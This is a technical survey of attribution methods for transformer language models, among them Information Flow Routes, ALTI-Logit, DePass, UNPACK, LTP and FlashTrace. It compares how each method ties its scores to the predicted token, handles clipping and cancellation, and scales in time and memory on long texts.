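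Ferrando and Voita could apply the method to ordinary text because it needs no specially designed prompts, whereas methods that replace activations usually need a contrasting prompt for each task. In 1,000 sentences processed by the language model Llama 2-7B, the state of the first full stop in a text passed through most of the layers almost unchanged, with importances near zero for both attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The full stop then played much the same role for later tokens as the marker that opens every text. Ferrando and Voita cite concurrent work that attributes this behaviour to an early feed-forward block. The scores may be near zero because such a block can write a very large vector, which makes everything added afterwards small by comparison.

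### One score per input token

An IFR graph shows which connections to inspect but does not rank the words of a document. The simplest way to rank them is to add up, over the layers, the importances of the edges that lead directly from each input position to the target position. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses IFR as a baseline for token attribution and describes it as measuring the direct contribution of the input to the answer.

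A direct score, like a single layer's attention weights, can credit an intermediate position instead of the original words. If the target uses a summary of a sentence stored in the state at the sentence's full stop, the score credits the full stop. Following the edges down through lower layers, or multiplying their scores along paths as ALTI does, would pass the credit on to the words the summary came from.

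Yuan and colleagues address a similar problem in models that answer questions about images by writing out their reasoning first. They score the direct connection from token $i$ to a later token $j$ with dot products instead of proximity:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\left[ \sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h} \left\langle \tilde f_i^{\,\ell,h}, \Delta_j^\ell \right\rangle \right]_+}{\|\Delta_j^\ell\|_2}$$

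Here $\Delta_j^\ell$ is the attention block's whole output at position $j$, and $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative values to zero. The vector $\tilde f_i$ is what the head copies from token $i$, minus the average over all input tokens of the same kind (image or text). The subtraction removes what these tokens have in common. Without it, a token could score high just because every token's vector somewhat resembles the output.

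They then divide $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$, and add up the paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma \widehat W + \gamma^2 \widehat W^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma \widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how much weight longer paths get. In one example, the visual evidence was an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest path, and 2nd when all paths counted. FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, takes an intermediate approach, repeating the trace through the generated text a limited number of times.

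The example shows how much the aggregation can matter, but it is only one case. Averaging over layers also loses the order of the layers. A path in $\widehat W^2$ can follow an edge from layer 20 with an edge from layer 3, although information cannot move from a later layer to an earlier one within a single pass. Information can return to the early layers in generated text, because the late-layer state at one position determines the next token, which the model then takes as input, but this cannot happen between two words of the prompt.

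### The choice of coordinates

The L1 norm depends on the axes used to write the vectors. If we rotate the axes of the earlier example by about 37 degrees, the importances change to 76, 20 and 4 per cent, so the third part now has a positive score. The rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, the angles between them, their Euclidean distances or their dot products.

| Score on the example | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
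|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| L1 proximity | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| L1 proximity, axes turned by 37 degrees | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Euclidean proximity | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Dot product with $y$, negatives set to zero | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Whether this matters depends on whether the coordinates of the residual stream mean anything. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues explain that individual coordinates have a special role when a function is applied to each entry separately, as inside a feed-forward block. No such function acts directly on the residual stream. In models such as Llama 2, normalisation only rescales the state, apart from learned factors that we can move into the next matrix. We could then rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with the same output for every text. IFR could give the original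 and rotated models different graphs. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can score identical functions differently, and this objection therefore applies to L1 proximity too.

Trained models are not arbitrarily rotated, though. Ferrando and colleagues chose L1 because a few coordinates were huge, which suggests that some axes are special. They also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that ALTI scores agreed more closely across the models than gradient scores did. Each model had learned its own coordinates, so the choice of axes probably makes little difference between models trained in the same way. The experiment did not cover models with deliberately rotated states or different training methods.

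### Cancellation and clipping

Replacing negative values with zero, called clipping, ensures that the importances are never negative and sum to one, so they can be used as edge weights. But clipping gives a part that opposed the result the same score as a part that did nothing. The signed scores of Liang and colleagues preserve this distinction.

Clipping can leave a head that removes information with no credit. If the running state is (10, 1) and a head adds (−2, 0), the new state is (8, 1). The head's vector points away from this state, so its proximity is zero and the residual vector gets all the credit, even if a later layer could find the answer only because the head reduced the first coordinate. Yuan and colleagues' score avoids this case because it compares the head's vector with what the attention block added, not with the whole new state. If no other head contributed to the block,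 this head would get full credit.

The scores also depend on whether a method clips before or after summing over heads. Suppose two heads read the same token, one adding (2, 0) and the other (−2, 0) to a residual vector of (5, 0), so that the token adds nothing overall. ALTI sums over heads before measuring proximity and gives the token zero. IFR scores the heads separately, clips the second one, and gives the token 2/7 of the total, or 29 per cent. A graph of components can reasonably show that the first head was active, but summing the same scores by token credits the token with a contribution that the second head cancelled.

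In an extreme case, clipping sets every proximity to zero, so the importance formula divides zero by zero and gives no scores. For example, if two parts have values of 10 and −9 in a single coordinate, their sum is 1, and both parts are much further from the sum than zero is. A large residual vector close to the new state makes this unlikely in practice, but the example shows that proximity works best when no part is much larger than the sum.

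### The threshold and the feed-forward block

Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the model and on what they wanted to show. The right value also depends on the length of the text. In a model with 12 heads per layer, the last position of a 100-token text has 1,200 incoming sub-edges, and their importances and that of the residual vector must sum to one. If attention has 30 per cent of the total and spreads it evenly over twelve sub-edges, each has 2.5 per cent, so a threshold of 0.01 keeps them all and one of 0.03 removes them all. With a fixed threshold, a head that gathers a little from many positions is more likely to be removed as the text gets longer, while a head that copies from one position remains.

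Feed-forward blocks usually have higher importance than attention heads. Ferrando and Voita expect this, because IFR splits the attention block into many small vectors but leaves the feed-forward block whole. The feed-forward output shares the total importance with only one other vector, the residual, while each attention sub-edge shares it with hundreds or thousands. A feed-forward block at 30 per cent and a head at 3 per cent may therefore be equally unusual among components of their own type, and ranking them in one list would be misleading. They suggest that separate thresholds are possible but did not try them. Splitting the feed-forward block by neurons would give it thousands of small vectors, and clipping would then also discard the neurons that oppose the result.

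The size of the feed-forward edge does not affect which input tokens the trace can reach. The feed-forward edge and the residual edge both lead from the same lower state, at the same position, to the state after the block. Their importances sum to one, so at least one of them always passes a threshold of a few per cent, and the trace continues downwards. Their relative size only decides whether the feed-forward block appears in the graph. The block still affects the token scores through the vector it adds to the residual stream. In later layers, this vector counts as part of the position's own state, even if the block computed it from information that attention had just brought in from other positions.

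## Why the scores do not depend on which token was predicted

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model will usually predict "Mary". We might ask why it predicted "Mary", or why it predicted "Mary" rather than "John". The answers can differ, because a component that raises the logits of both names by the same amount helps explain why the model predicted a name, but not why that name was "Mary". Information Flow Routes gives the same map for both questions, and would give that map for any other token in the vocabulary.

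### No unembedding direction

IFR compares each vector with the sum it is part of and never uses the unembedding matrix. Suppose a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices predicts "Mary", and we swap the unembedding columns for "Mary" and "John". The model now predicts "John", but its hidden states are unchanged, so every IFR score stays the same. ALTI and attention rollout scores also stay the same.

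If the answer has several tokens, they enter the calculation only as input, because the model processes each token before it generates the next. FlashTrace adds up the states across the target span and measures proximity to the total, again without using a logit.

The scores still have some connection to the prediction. The trace starts at the position that made it, and the final state there determines every logit. A very short vector gets a low proximity score, and it also can't directly change any logit by much. But the connection weakens further down the trace. The model used its state at "Mary" both to predict the next word, "and", and to supply information to later positions. A head at the end of the sentence may read only part of that state, yet IFR scores the vectors that formed it by how close they are to the whole state.

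The example from the previous section shows how much the missing direction can matter. The parts $z_1 = (3, 0)$, $z_2 = (1, 2)$ and $z_3 = (0, -1)$ add up to (4, 1), and their importances are 75, 25 and 0 per cent. Let (4, 1) be the final state, and ignore the final normalisation, which only rescales it. Each part's effect on the logit difference between two candidate answers is its dot product with the direction given by one answer's unembedding column minus the other's.

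| Direction separating the two answers | Effect of $z_1$ | Effect of $z_2$ | Effect of $z_3$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

If the direction is (1, 0), the importances are exactly right. If it is (0, 1), the part with 75 per cent has no effect, and the part with 0 per cent halves the answer's lead. If it is (1, −1), the part with 25 per cent reduces the lead and the part with 0 per cent increases it.

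L1 proximity does in fact contain a direction of its own. If no entry of $z$ overshoots the matching entry of the sum $y$, then before clipping

$$\|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1 = \sum_k \text{sign}(y_k)\, z_k$$

This is a dot product, like a contribution to a logit, but its direction consists of the signs of the state's own entries. In the example, that direction is (1, 1), which gives 3 for $z_1$ and −1 for $z_3$. It would also give 3 for $z_2$, but $z_2$ overshoots in one coordinate, so its score is 1. Proximity is therefore a good guide to the answer to the extent that this direction agrees with the one separating the candidates. The two directions need not agree even when the answer has a large lead over the other candidate. In the last row of the table, the lead is 3, but the separating direction (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1). In a model with 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated directions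 typically have a cosine of about 1/64.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge this gap in FlashTrace, which uses the same proximity formula. They write that the score measures a token's "informational contribution", meaning how much of its representation reaches the target span, and not a direct causal effect. They use tests that alter the input to show that the scores predict causal importance. That is reasonable, but the link is then an empirical finding about the models and texts they tested, and the score's definition does not guarantee it.

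### Sign and attention routing

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) also criticize IFR because its scores have no sign and because it follows only the values that attention copies. Both criticisms are separate from output grounding.

Restoring the sign would not tie the scores to the answer. Without clipping, $z_3$ would score −1, which only means that it points away from the state. That sign is correct if the separating direction is (0, 1), but wrong if it is (1, −1), because $z_3$ then supports the answer. Determining whether a part supports or opposes an answer requires both a sign and the answer's direction. In GPT-2 small, some late heads attend to "Mary" in sentences like the one above and raise that name's logit, while others attend to the same name and lower it. IFR can show both kinds as positive contributions.

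The other criticism concerns the attention weights. A head sets these by comparing a query from the position being updated with a key from each source position. A word can therefore influence the answer by changing a query or a key, even if the head copies nothing from that word.

Suppose a head at the end of our sentence attends only to "Mary" and the first "John". It would add 4 to the logit difference between the names if all its weight were on "Mary", and subtract 4 if all of it were on the first "John". If the repeated "John" changes the query so that the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on the first "John", the head's contribution rises from 0 to 3.2. Splitting the head's output with the new weights held fixed gives 3.6 to "Mary", −0.4 to the first "John", and nothing to the repeated "John", even though it caused the entire rise. The repeated "John" may get credit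 elsewhere for vectors it added to the state, but not for redirecting attention.

Scores of 3.6 and −0.4 are signed and in units of the logit difference, so a method can have full output grounding and still miss this effect. Such a method could overlook evidence like the phrase "the author of the play" in Liang and colleagues' example, because the phrase determines which name to use but does not contain the name.

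### Direct logit attribution and ALTI-Logit

Direct logit attribution brings in the answer's direction without gradients. If $u_w$ is the unembedding direction of token $w$, with the final normalisation folded in, then the logit at position $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_t^\ell \cdot u_w + \text{FFN}_t^\ell \cdot u_w \right)$$

where $x_t^0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are what the attention and feed-forward blocks added at that position. The attention term splits further by source position. If $c_{tj}^\ell$ is the vector that all the heads in layer $\ell$ together copy from position $j$, its contribution is $c_{tj}^\ell \cdot u_w$. The attention weights and normalisation stay at their values from the run.

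We can answer "why Mary and not John?" by replacing $u_w$ with $u_w - u_f$, where $f$ is the rejected token, called the foil. A head that lowers John's logit by 2 and leaves Mary's unchanged scores 0 if the target is Mary's logit, but 2 if the target is the difference. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which explains a single logit, misses this kind of suppression.

Another option is the log-probability, which accounts for all competing tokens. To first order, its direction is $u_w - \sum_v p_v u_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. This vector shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of $w$, which is the saturation problem again. Chen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the unweighted average of all the unembedding vectors from $u_w$ instead. A component that raises every logit equally then scores zero, which is correct because raising them equally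 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of the direction. They used two translation models, a German-to-English model they trained themselves and the multilingual model M2M. Using the attention that reads from the source sentence, they paired each English word with the German word that scored highest for it. They measured the error rate of these pairings against 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned. The rates below are for each model's best layer.

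| Score for each source word | German-to-English model | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6% | 96.4% |
| Length of the copied vector | 41.4% | not reported |
| Closeness to the attention block's output | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| Contribution to the logit of the English word | 26.0% | 27.3% |

The last two scores use the same copied vectors, but one compares them with the attention block's output and the other with the unembedding direction of the word to be explained. Using the unembedding direction lowered the error rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Kobayashi and colleagues reported a lower rate for vector length in their own experiment, so only comparisons within the table are safe. Part of the improvement arises because the reference translation may contain a word that the model would not have predicted, and only the logit score depends on which word is being explained. This is an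 advantage of output grounding. However, human alignments mark which words correspond, and these may not be the words the model relied on.

As a score for input tokens, direct logit attribution has the weakness of any direct score: it can credit an intermediate position instead of the original words. ALTI-Logit, from the same paper, handles this by combining the logit contributions with ALTI. Let $M^{\ell-1}$ be the product of ALTI's matrices up to layer $\ell - 1$, so that its entry $(j, s)$ is the share of input token $s$ in the state at position $j$. The score of token $s$ is

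$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{j \le t} \left( c_{tj}^\ell \cdot u_w \right) M_{js}^{\ell-1}$$

If two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and a token accounts for half of the first position's state and a quarter of the second's, the token's score is 5 + 1 = 6.

The answer's direction enters this formula only at the target position. The shares in $M$ come from proximity and are the same for every answer. Suppose a position contributes 10 logits, its state is the sum of the three parts from the earlier example, and the head reads only the second coordinate. ALTI-Logit divides the 10 logits into 7.5, 2.5 and 0, but the parts actually contributed 0, 20 and −10.

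Ferrando and colleagues also tested the scores on grammatical choices, such as "has" or "have", where a particular earlier word determines the correct form. In GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit and the simpler version without the mixing matrix both ranked that word higher on average than gradient and erasure methods did. The mixing matrix helped most with subject-verb agreement, where the subject can be far from the verb. They did not include plain ALTI in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the answer's direction contributed.

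ALTI-Logit's token scores also leave out what the feed-forward blocks added at the target position. Those contributions can matter, since the same paper identifies a single neuron that consistently favours singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that". The method's decomposition also depends on the model's architecture, so *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* had to adapt it for Llama models, which use a different kind of normalisation and share keys and values between heads.

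### Carrying each token's part forward

ALTI reduces vectors to single numbers at every layer, so the answer's direction cannot be applied to them afterwards. A method can avoid this by keeping the vectors until the end.

DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text classifiers, does this. It stores each state as a set of vectors, one for each input token, and carries the set through every layer. It then passes the vectors through the classifier's output layer, which gives each token a signed score for each class. DecompX holds the attention weights, the normalisation, and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input fixed.

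Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the idea to language models that generate text. At the start, the state at each position has a single non-zero part, the embedding of its own token. The parts then go through the layers as follows:

- **Normalisation** multiplies every part by the same factors, taken from the ordinary run.
- **Attention** uses the ordinary run's weights. The part that belongs to token $m$ at the new position is the weighted sum of token $m$'s parts at the source positions, after the value and output matrices, plus the part already there.
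- **Feed-forward blocks** keep each neuron's output from the ordinary run and divide it among the tokens. If token $m$'s part adds $a_m$ to the neuron's input, its share is $e^{a_m} / \sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}$.

After the last layer, each token's score is the dot product of its part of the final hidden state with the target token's unembedding direction, and the scores add up to the logit. Because the target enters only at this point, the same vectors can be used to explain both why the model predicted "Mary" and why it did not predict "John", with little computation for each. The target doesn't have to be a token. Hong and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect untruthful statements from hidden states, then use its direction to find which input words led to an "untruthful" label.

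The scores add up exactly, but this does not make the division correct. Suppose three tokens add 3, 0 and −1 to a neuron's input. DePass gives them 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent of the neuron's output, so even the token that added nothing and the token that reduced the input get positive shares. DecompX's fixed ratio would instead give them 150, 0 and −50 per cent, which keeps the second share at zero and the third negative. But its shares grow very large when the inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 3, 0 and −2.9 would get 3,000, 0 and −2,900 per cent. Both rules recover the neuron's output exactly, so completeness is not a reason to prefer either one.

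DePass uses no gradients or altered text, but it needs far more arithmetic and memory than an ordinary forward pass. For a text of 5,000 tokens and a model with 4,096 coordinates, the full set of parts has about 100 billion numbers at each layer, compared with 20 million for the ordinary states. Software can process the tokens in batches, but the work still grows with the number of parts. DePass also gives no credit for changes in attention, because it holds the attention weights fixed.

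### Tracing back from the answer

UNPACK, the method of Chen and colleagues, works backward from the output and does follow queries and keys. It runs the model once and computes every component's direct contribution to the target logit or logit difference. It then passes each component's credit down to whatever influenced it, until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

For an attention head, the method divides the credit among the source positions and then among the earlier components that affected the head there. It does this separately for keys, queries and values, giving each a third of the credit. The repeated "John" can therefore receive credit for changing a query. For a feed-forward block, the method divides the credit among the neurons and then among the components that fed each neuron. The equal thirds are a choice and do not follow from the model, but including all three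 branches greatly improved the token rankings in Chen and colleagues' tests on sentences like our example.

UNPACK limits the effect of near-cancellation by putting a floor on the denominator used to calculate shares. The share of contribution $r_i$ is normally $r_i / \sum_j r_j$. UNPACK keeps the size of the denominator at or above 0.8 times $\sum_j |r_j|$, so no share can exceed 1.25 in size. For contributions of 0, 2 and −1, the ordinary shares are 0, 2 and −1, and the floor reduces them to 0, 0.83 and −0.42. This preserves their order and signs, but they now sum to about 0.42 instead of 1, so 58 per cent of the credit is lost.

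Output grounding is only partial in UNPACK. The answer's direction determines how much credit each component starts with, and whether that credit is positive or negative. At deeper steps this direction no longer describes what a component wrote, so the basic version divides a head's credit by attention weights alone. In the variant that Chen and colleagues chose for most of their experiments, even the initial division among source tokens depends on how well each copied vector matches the output of the attention block. Suppose a block with one head copies $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ from three tokens, and the separating direction is (0, 1). The head gets a credit of 1, which is correct. The method then divides it into 0.71, 0.35 and −0.06, whereas the tokens' direct effects are 0, 2 and −1. (This leaves out a centring step that makes little sense with two coordinates.)

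The number of component pairs to score grows with the square of the number of layers. Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and expect that larger models may need further shortcuts.

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), which had the earlier name Dual Path Attribution, carries the answer's direction down through every layer. Its advantage over DePass comes from a simple fact about linear maps. With the attention weights, the normalisation and the neurons' behaviour held fixed, we can describe the route from the embedding $x_s$ to the final state by a matrix $A_s$. The contribution of token $s$ to the logit is then

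$$(x_s A_s)\, u_w = x_s\, (A_s u_w)$$

The left side carries each token forward and applies the answer's direction at the end, while the right side carries that direction backward and applies it to each embedding. A single backward calculation gives $A_s u_w$ for every token, but each new answer requires another calculation. Carrying tokens forward is therefore better for many questions about a short text, and carrying the direction backward for one question about a long text. LTP and DePass still produce different scores because they treat neurons and attention differently.

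Jantsch and colleagues give half of a head's weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths. The value path holds the attention weights fixed, as in the other methods. For queries and keys, they use the slope of the softmax, so a source token matters if attending to it more would raise the target logit. They also split each SwiGLU neuron's weight equally between the gate and the entries it controls. The best weighting gave more to the value path for ranking input tokens than for ranking heads and neurons.

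A slope can underestimate the effect of a large shift in attention. In the earlier example, the repeated "John" moved the weights from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1 and added 3.2 to the logit difference. The slope at the final weights is 0.72 per unit of difference between the two attention scores, and reaching those weights takes a difference of about 2.2 units. The estimate is therefore about 1.6, half of the true effect, and LTP's path weighting reduces it further. Liang and colleagues avoid this error by using the change in attention weights between the original and masked runs. If masking the repeated "John" restored equal weights, their calculation would give the correct value, $0.4 \times 4 + (-0.4) \times (-4) = 3.2$.

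LTP needs a backward pass, so it is not forward-only. The softmax approximation also loses about 2.3 per cent of the credit per layer, so the scores do not add up to the logit.

| Method | Where the answer's direction enters | Credit for changing queries or keys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | Nowhere | No | One forward pass |
| Direct logit attribution | At the target position, for direct effects only | No | One forward pass |
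| ALTI-Logit | At the target position, with proximity below it | No | One forward pass and a mixing matrix for each layer |
| DePass | After the last layer, on vectors kept for every token | No | Memory and arithmetic that grow with the number of tokens |
| UNPACK | In the initial credit, and only partly below it | Yes | One forward pass and comparisons between all pairs of layers |
| LTP | At every layer | Yes, to first order | One forward and one backward pass, with stored activations |

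### Questions without a target token

For some questions, it helps that the scores do not depend on the predicted token. Translation models sometimes hallucinate, producing a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source text. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) used an extension of ALTI to measure how much of each translation came from the source sentence and how much from the words already generated. A low source share was a good indicator of the most severe hallucinations, in which the translation is detached from the source.

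This test needs no target token or foil, because it concerns the model's use of the source as a whole. Logit contributions could be misleading here. If some source words add 5 to a word's logit and others subtract 5, their total is zero, even though the model drew heavily on the source. Proximity avoids this problem by never counting a contribution as negative. The test needs something close to what Pan and colleagues call informational contribution.

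A normal source share does not show that a translation is correct. If a model translates "Mary gave John a drink" as though John had given it to Mary, it may have drawn on the source as much as it would have for a correct translation. To find out why it chose the wrong name, we would have to compare that name with the correct one.

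## Running time and memory on long contexts and long answers

Models that reason in writing can produce thousands of tokens before answering, so the target span may be far longer than the question. Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace for such spans and report that it is more than 130 times faster than existing methods. Most of that gain comes from explaining the whole span in one calculation, which gradient methods can also do.

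### Counting the work

Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the whole text, including the model's answer, and $M$ the number in the target span. Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time, so to explain the whole span they run $M$ times and average the scores.

In one run, a forward-only method that uses proximity compares the target's state with a vector from every source token in every layer. With $L$ layers and $D$ coordinates per vector, the whole span takes about $L \cdot M \cdot N \cdot D$ operations. Pan and colleagues write this as $O(MN)$ because $L$ and $D$ are fixed for a given model. A span of 1,000 tokens in a text of 5,000 has up to five million token pairs to compare in each layer.

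A gradient method that attributes each target token separately needs $M$ backward passes. Each pass covers up to $N$ positions, so the running time also grows at least as fast as $MN$. Integrated gradients repeats these passes at every step along its path. With 20 steps and 5,000 target tokens, it needs 100,000 pairs of forward and backward passes.

Deleting source tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per source token, however long the span is, because a single pass gives the probability of every token in the span.

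### What a backward pass has to keep

A backward pass needs numbers from the forward pass because most steps in a transformer are not linear. If a step computes $y = ab$, the slope of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so the software still needs $b$ when the backward pass reaches that step. This applies to attention, which multiplies weights by value vectors, and to the gates in feed-forward blocks. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the first layer's values must be kept until the end.

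Suppose a model with 36 layers, 32 heads per layer and 4,096 coordinates per state processes a text of 5,000 tokens, storing each number in two bytes. One state per position takes 41 MB per layer, or about 1.5 GB for the whole model. A backward pass uses several arrays of this size in each layer, and wider ones inside the feed-forward blocks. The attention weights take about 29 GB, even without storing the half that is always zero.

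Checkpointing avoids most of this storage. If the software keeps only the state that enters each layer, recomputing the rest takes about one extra forward pass. If it also recomputes the attention weights in small blocks, memory grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A forward-only method can in principle discard each layer's activations once it has scored that layer, but only if it can score the layers in the order the model runs them. Scores that add up direct contributions from each layer allow this. Information Flow Routes and RIFT start from the answer and work down through the layers, so they use the first layer's activations last and, like a backward pass, must either store activations or recompute them.

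### Scoring the whole span at once

FlashTrace reduces the work by adding up the target positions before it measures proximity. For a span $S$, the target is the sum of the states, $Y_S = \sum_{i \in S} y_i$. The contribution of source token $j$ through one head is likewise a sum over the span:

$$Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

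The vector $v_j$ and the normalisation factor inside $x_j$ come out of the sum because they depend only on the source position. If three target tokens give a source the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and $v_j$ is (2, 1), the total contribution is 0.6 times (2, 1), or (1.2, 0.6). FlashTrace then makes a single comparison, between this vector and $Y_S$. The residual vectors also add up over the span, so the method can score the residual stream in the same way.

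The number of operations falls from $L \cdot M \cdot N \cdot D$ to about $L \cdot N \cdot (M + D)$. Pan and colleagues call this linear in the length of the text, $O(N)$. They treat the remaining $MN$ term as negligible because it involves adding single numbers instead of comparing vectors. But for a 5,000-token span in a model with 4,096 coordinates, that term is slightly more than half of the count. If the answer makes up most of the text, $M$ grows with $N$ and the count is again quadratic, although the operations in that term are simple additions.

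The same factoring works if the target tokens have different weights. FlashTrace uses this to trace back through the reasoning tokens in a second step, weighting each one by its score from the first.

### What the sum loses

The result differs from the average of $M$ separate explanations because proximity is not additive. Two examples with a single coordinate show that both errors are possible.

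Suppose a source adds 1 to each of two target states, which end up at 5 and −4. Scoring the states separately gives the source a proximity of 1 to the first and 0 to the second, because adding 1 moves away from −4. Combining the states gives a target of 1 and a contribution of 2. The contribution is then 1 away from the target, the same as the target's distance from zero, so the proximity is 0 and the source loses the credit it had for the first state.

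Now suppose the source adds 3 and 1 to states that end up at 1 and 9. Taken separately, the first proximity is 0, because 3 overshoots 1, and the second is 1. Taken together, the target is 10 and the contribution is 4, which gives a proximity of 4 because summing hides the overshoot.

Pan and colleagues call the first kind of error semantic cancellation, but they did not see it harm their results. Attention weights are never negative, so one source's contributions through one head all point the same way and cannot cancel each other, but the target states can. A sum also gives more influence to positions with long state vectors, whereas averaging normalised scores counts every target token equally.

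To measure the total loss, Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that runs IFR separately for every reasoning token. They used 100 questions from MoreHopQA, which require several steps of reasoning. The exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. They then deleted the highest-scoring input tokens in stages and measured the probability the model still gave its response. The resulting error, called RISE, was 0.116 for the exhaustive version and 0.128 for FlashTrace, where lower is better. A related measure, MAS, was 0.193 for the exhaustive version and 0.205 for FlashTrace.

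Ordinary IFR had a RISE of 0.146 on the same data set, so FlashTrace kept about 60 per cent of the exhaustive version's improvement over ordinary IFR. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a sixteenfold saving in time, but the claim that FlashTrace "matches" the exhaustive version is too strong. Pan and colleagues recommend the exhaustive version when an answer depends on many small pieces of evidence, because FlashTrace then spreads its scores thinly and may leave important tokens out of the top ranks.

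### Measured times

The figure of 130 comes from a test with a 5,000-token target span on a machine with five Nvidia A800 GPUs of 80 GB each. FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds. IFR, the fastest of the other methods, took more than 38 minutes, or almost half a second per target token. Based on operation counts alone, the ratio would be about 2,250. The measured ratio is much smaller, presumably because FlashTrace also spends time on the forward pass, the vectors $v_j$ and other overheads.

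The input in this test had only 100 tokens, so the result covers long answers but not long documents. Integrated gradients, integrated gradients applied to attention weights, and deletion all ran out of memory on longer texts. Deletion probably ran out because of how it was implemented, since the method only has to read off probabilities, which takes very little memory beyond that of an ordinary run.

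When the answer is short, most of FlashTrace's advantage disappears. Pan and colleagues also timed three methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions with short answers that combine facts from several passages:

| Length of text | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.19 s | 3.58 s | 5.10 s |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.63 s | 9.12 s | 12.71 s |

AttnLRP uses a backward pass, yet it was at least three times as fast as either forward-only method. Doubling the text multiplied its time by 2.2 and FlashTrace's by 2.5, so the gap between them grew. One likely reason for AttnLRP's speed is that a backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, which GPUs compute very quickly, while L1 distances cannot be written as matrix products. AttnLRP had much worse deletion scores in this test.

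RIFT is much faster once the attention weights are available. Jin and colleagues report 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on a single CPU thread, excluding the forward pass. Their synthetic test prompts had only 129 to 298 tokens. The time grows with the square of the length, so scaling up the 3.4-millisecond figure gives about a second for a 5,000-token text.

That second is the time needed to explain one target position. RIFT finds the best path to each target separately, so explaining a 5,000-token span would take 5,000 sweeps, or up to about 80 minutes on the same thread. Attention rollout needs only one sweep for the whole span, because its scores are sums over paths and a sweep that starts with weight on every target position gives their total.

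### The full attention matrix

All these methods need attention weights, which the usual software never stores. Modern systems compute attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that calculates the weights and the weighted sum together. The best-known one, FlashAttention, processes the matrix of weights in blocks, keeping only running totals and discarding each block after use. It computes the weighted sum exactly but doesn't return the weights, so Jin and colleagues had to run their models with a slower form of attention that stores them.

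A forward-only method therefore usually needs a second forward pass over the finished text, because the run that generated the answer did not keep what the method uses. It also has to find room for the weights. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, calculate that a single attention matrix for 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB at two bytes per weight. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, has 34 layers with 8 heads each, which makes 272 matrices and 5.4 TB. (They give a total of 3.84 TB, which does not agree with their own figures.)

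Pan and colleagues measured the effect at 2,048 tokens in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Keeping every layer's attention weights used 35.4 GiB of GPU memory at the peak and took 1.98 seconds. Recomputing each layer's weights when FlashTrace needed them, then discarding them, used 13.4 GiB and took 2.81 seconds. The 22 GiB difference should grow with the square of the length. At 4,096 tokens it would be about 88 GiB, more than one of their GPUs can hold.

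FlashTrace does not need to store even one full layer of weights. It uses only their sum over the target positions, which is one number per head and source token. A program could compute these sums block by block, as a fused kernel does with its own totals. The method therefore does not require quadratic memory, though simple implementations use it. RIFT needs the individual weights, but it could also recompute them in blocks as it works down through the layers.

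### Sparse tracing

Rosser and colleagues avoid the full matrix by looking only for its strongest entries. Their algorithm, Stream, divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block of positions that attend, it searches for the $k$ most relevant blocks to attend to:

1. Split the text into $k$ equal segments, and split each segment in half.
2. Take one block from each half and score it by the largest dot product between any of its keys and any query in the attending block.
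3. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Split the halves that remain and repeat until each one is a single block.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so for a fixed $k$ the time is $O(N \log N)$ and the memory $O(N)$. But the search judges each half by one sampled block, so it can discard an important block in the first round because the block sampled from its half looked irrelevant.

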